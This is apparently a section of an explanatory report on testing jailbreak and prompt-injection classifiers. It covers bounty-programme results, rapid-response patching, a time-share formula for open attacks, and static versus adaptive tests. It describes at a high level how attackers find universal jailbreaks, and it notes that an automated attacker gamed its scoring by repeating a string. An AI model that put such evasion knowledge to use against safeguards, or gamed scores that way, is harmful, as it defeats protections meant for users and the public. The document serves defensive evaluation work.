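The newer systems refused less than the first one, so their better results do not come from flagging more. The cost savings are also clear. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because serious failures were so rare, with 14 in total across the first and last systems. If those two systems had been equally robust per attempt, the last one would have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time by chance. The same calculation for the last system and the two-stage system gives about 50%. The guarded version of Claude, the questions and the payment rules also changed between systems.

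A test that finds no universal jailbreak can still miss one. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The last system held up through about 1,736 hours of attacks, which is strong evidence about attackers with similar skills and incentives but weaker evidence about better-equipped ones.

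An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had worked against the separate classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attack success rate that doesn't include answer quality would count both attacks as complete successes.

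### Patching quickly instead

If attackers will eventually succeed, a company can try to limit how long each success lasts. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a defence can adapt after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. The researchers generated many more jailbreaks like the ones observed, then retrained the classifier that guards the chatbot. Retraining substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks both similar and dissimilar to the observed ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The researchers found that generating extra examples was important for resisting new jailbreaks.

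A rough calculation shows when this might be enough. Suppose that attackers need s days on average to find a new attack after each patch, and the company needs p days to notice and block it. Then

share of time with a working attack = p / (s + p)

With s = 30 and p = 2, a working attack exists about 6% of the time. Either doubling s or halving p reduces that to about 3%, so a faster response can help as much as a more robust classifier. But if the company takes 30 days to notice the attack, a working attack exists 50% of the time.

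The strategy therefore works better against spam than against requests for weapons instructions. Spammers send so many messages that defenders soon see their new tricks, and each message that gets through does little harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need to succeed only once, and has a strong reason to keep the method secret.

A hasty patch can also make a classifier block harmless text. Adding two dozen attacks to the training data made Akhi's classifier block most harmless encoded prompts. The blue team should therefore test a patch on harmless texts that resemble the new attack before releasing it.

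### What static tests are still good for

Static test sets take little effort to use, and two teams can test different classifiers on exactly the same texts. Results from human attackers are harder to compare. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, attacks on five of the six models succeeded more often with the Prompt Guard 2 detector in place than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rates were 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The researchers warn that entrants ranged from experts to beginners and that some may have submitted attacks in bulk, so the share of successful submissions depends more on who took part than on the defence.

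Blue teams also need static sets to develop a classifier. Anthropic's researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming to compare ways of training their probe and of combining it with other classifiers. They could not have tested every variant with 1,700 hours of human attacks. They used only exchanges from people whose attacks had never appeared in the training data, which made the test harder. But they also used these exchanges to choose the weights for each pair of classifiers, so the combinations' scores are slightly inflated.

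A bad result on a static set is also more conclusive than a good one. If a filter misses 40% of a public collection, any spammer can copy the messages it missed. And many attackers never adapt. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, and a recent static set may predict the miss rate for those attacks quite well. Fomin, whose leave-one-dataset-out test uses static data, considers static tests and adaptive attacks complementary.

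Adaptive tests are needed when someone has a strong reason to get past the classifier, but they can understate or overstate its robustness. An automated attacker may exploit the scoring instead of the defence. One that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to score higher by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about robustness. A weak attacker makes any classifier look good, so testers should confirm that the attack works without the defence, tell the attackers how the defence works, and report how long they tried. Even if an attack rarely succeeds at one compute budget, it might succeed more often at a larger one, as Howe and colleagues' measurements showed.

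A sensible blue team would run static sets on every checkpoint, rerun known attack programs on the few best ones, and pay for human attackers only once it has a version it intends to use. Those attackers should face the same threshold as customers will, unlike the participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme. The team can then add whatever they find to the static set for later versions.
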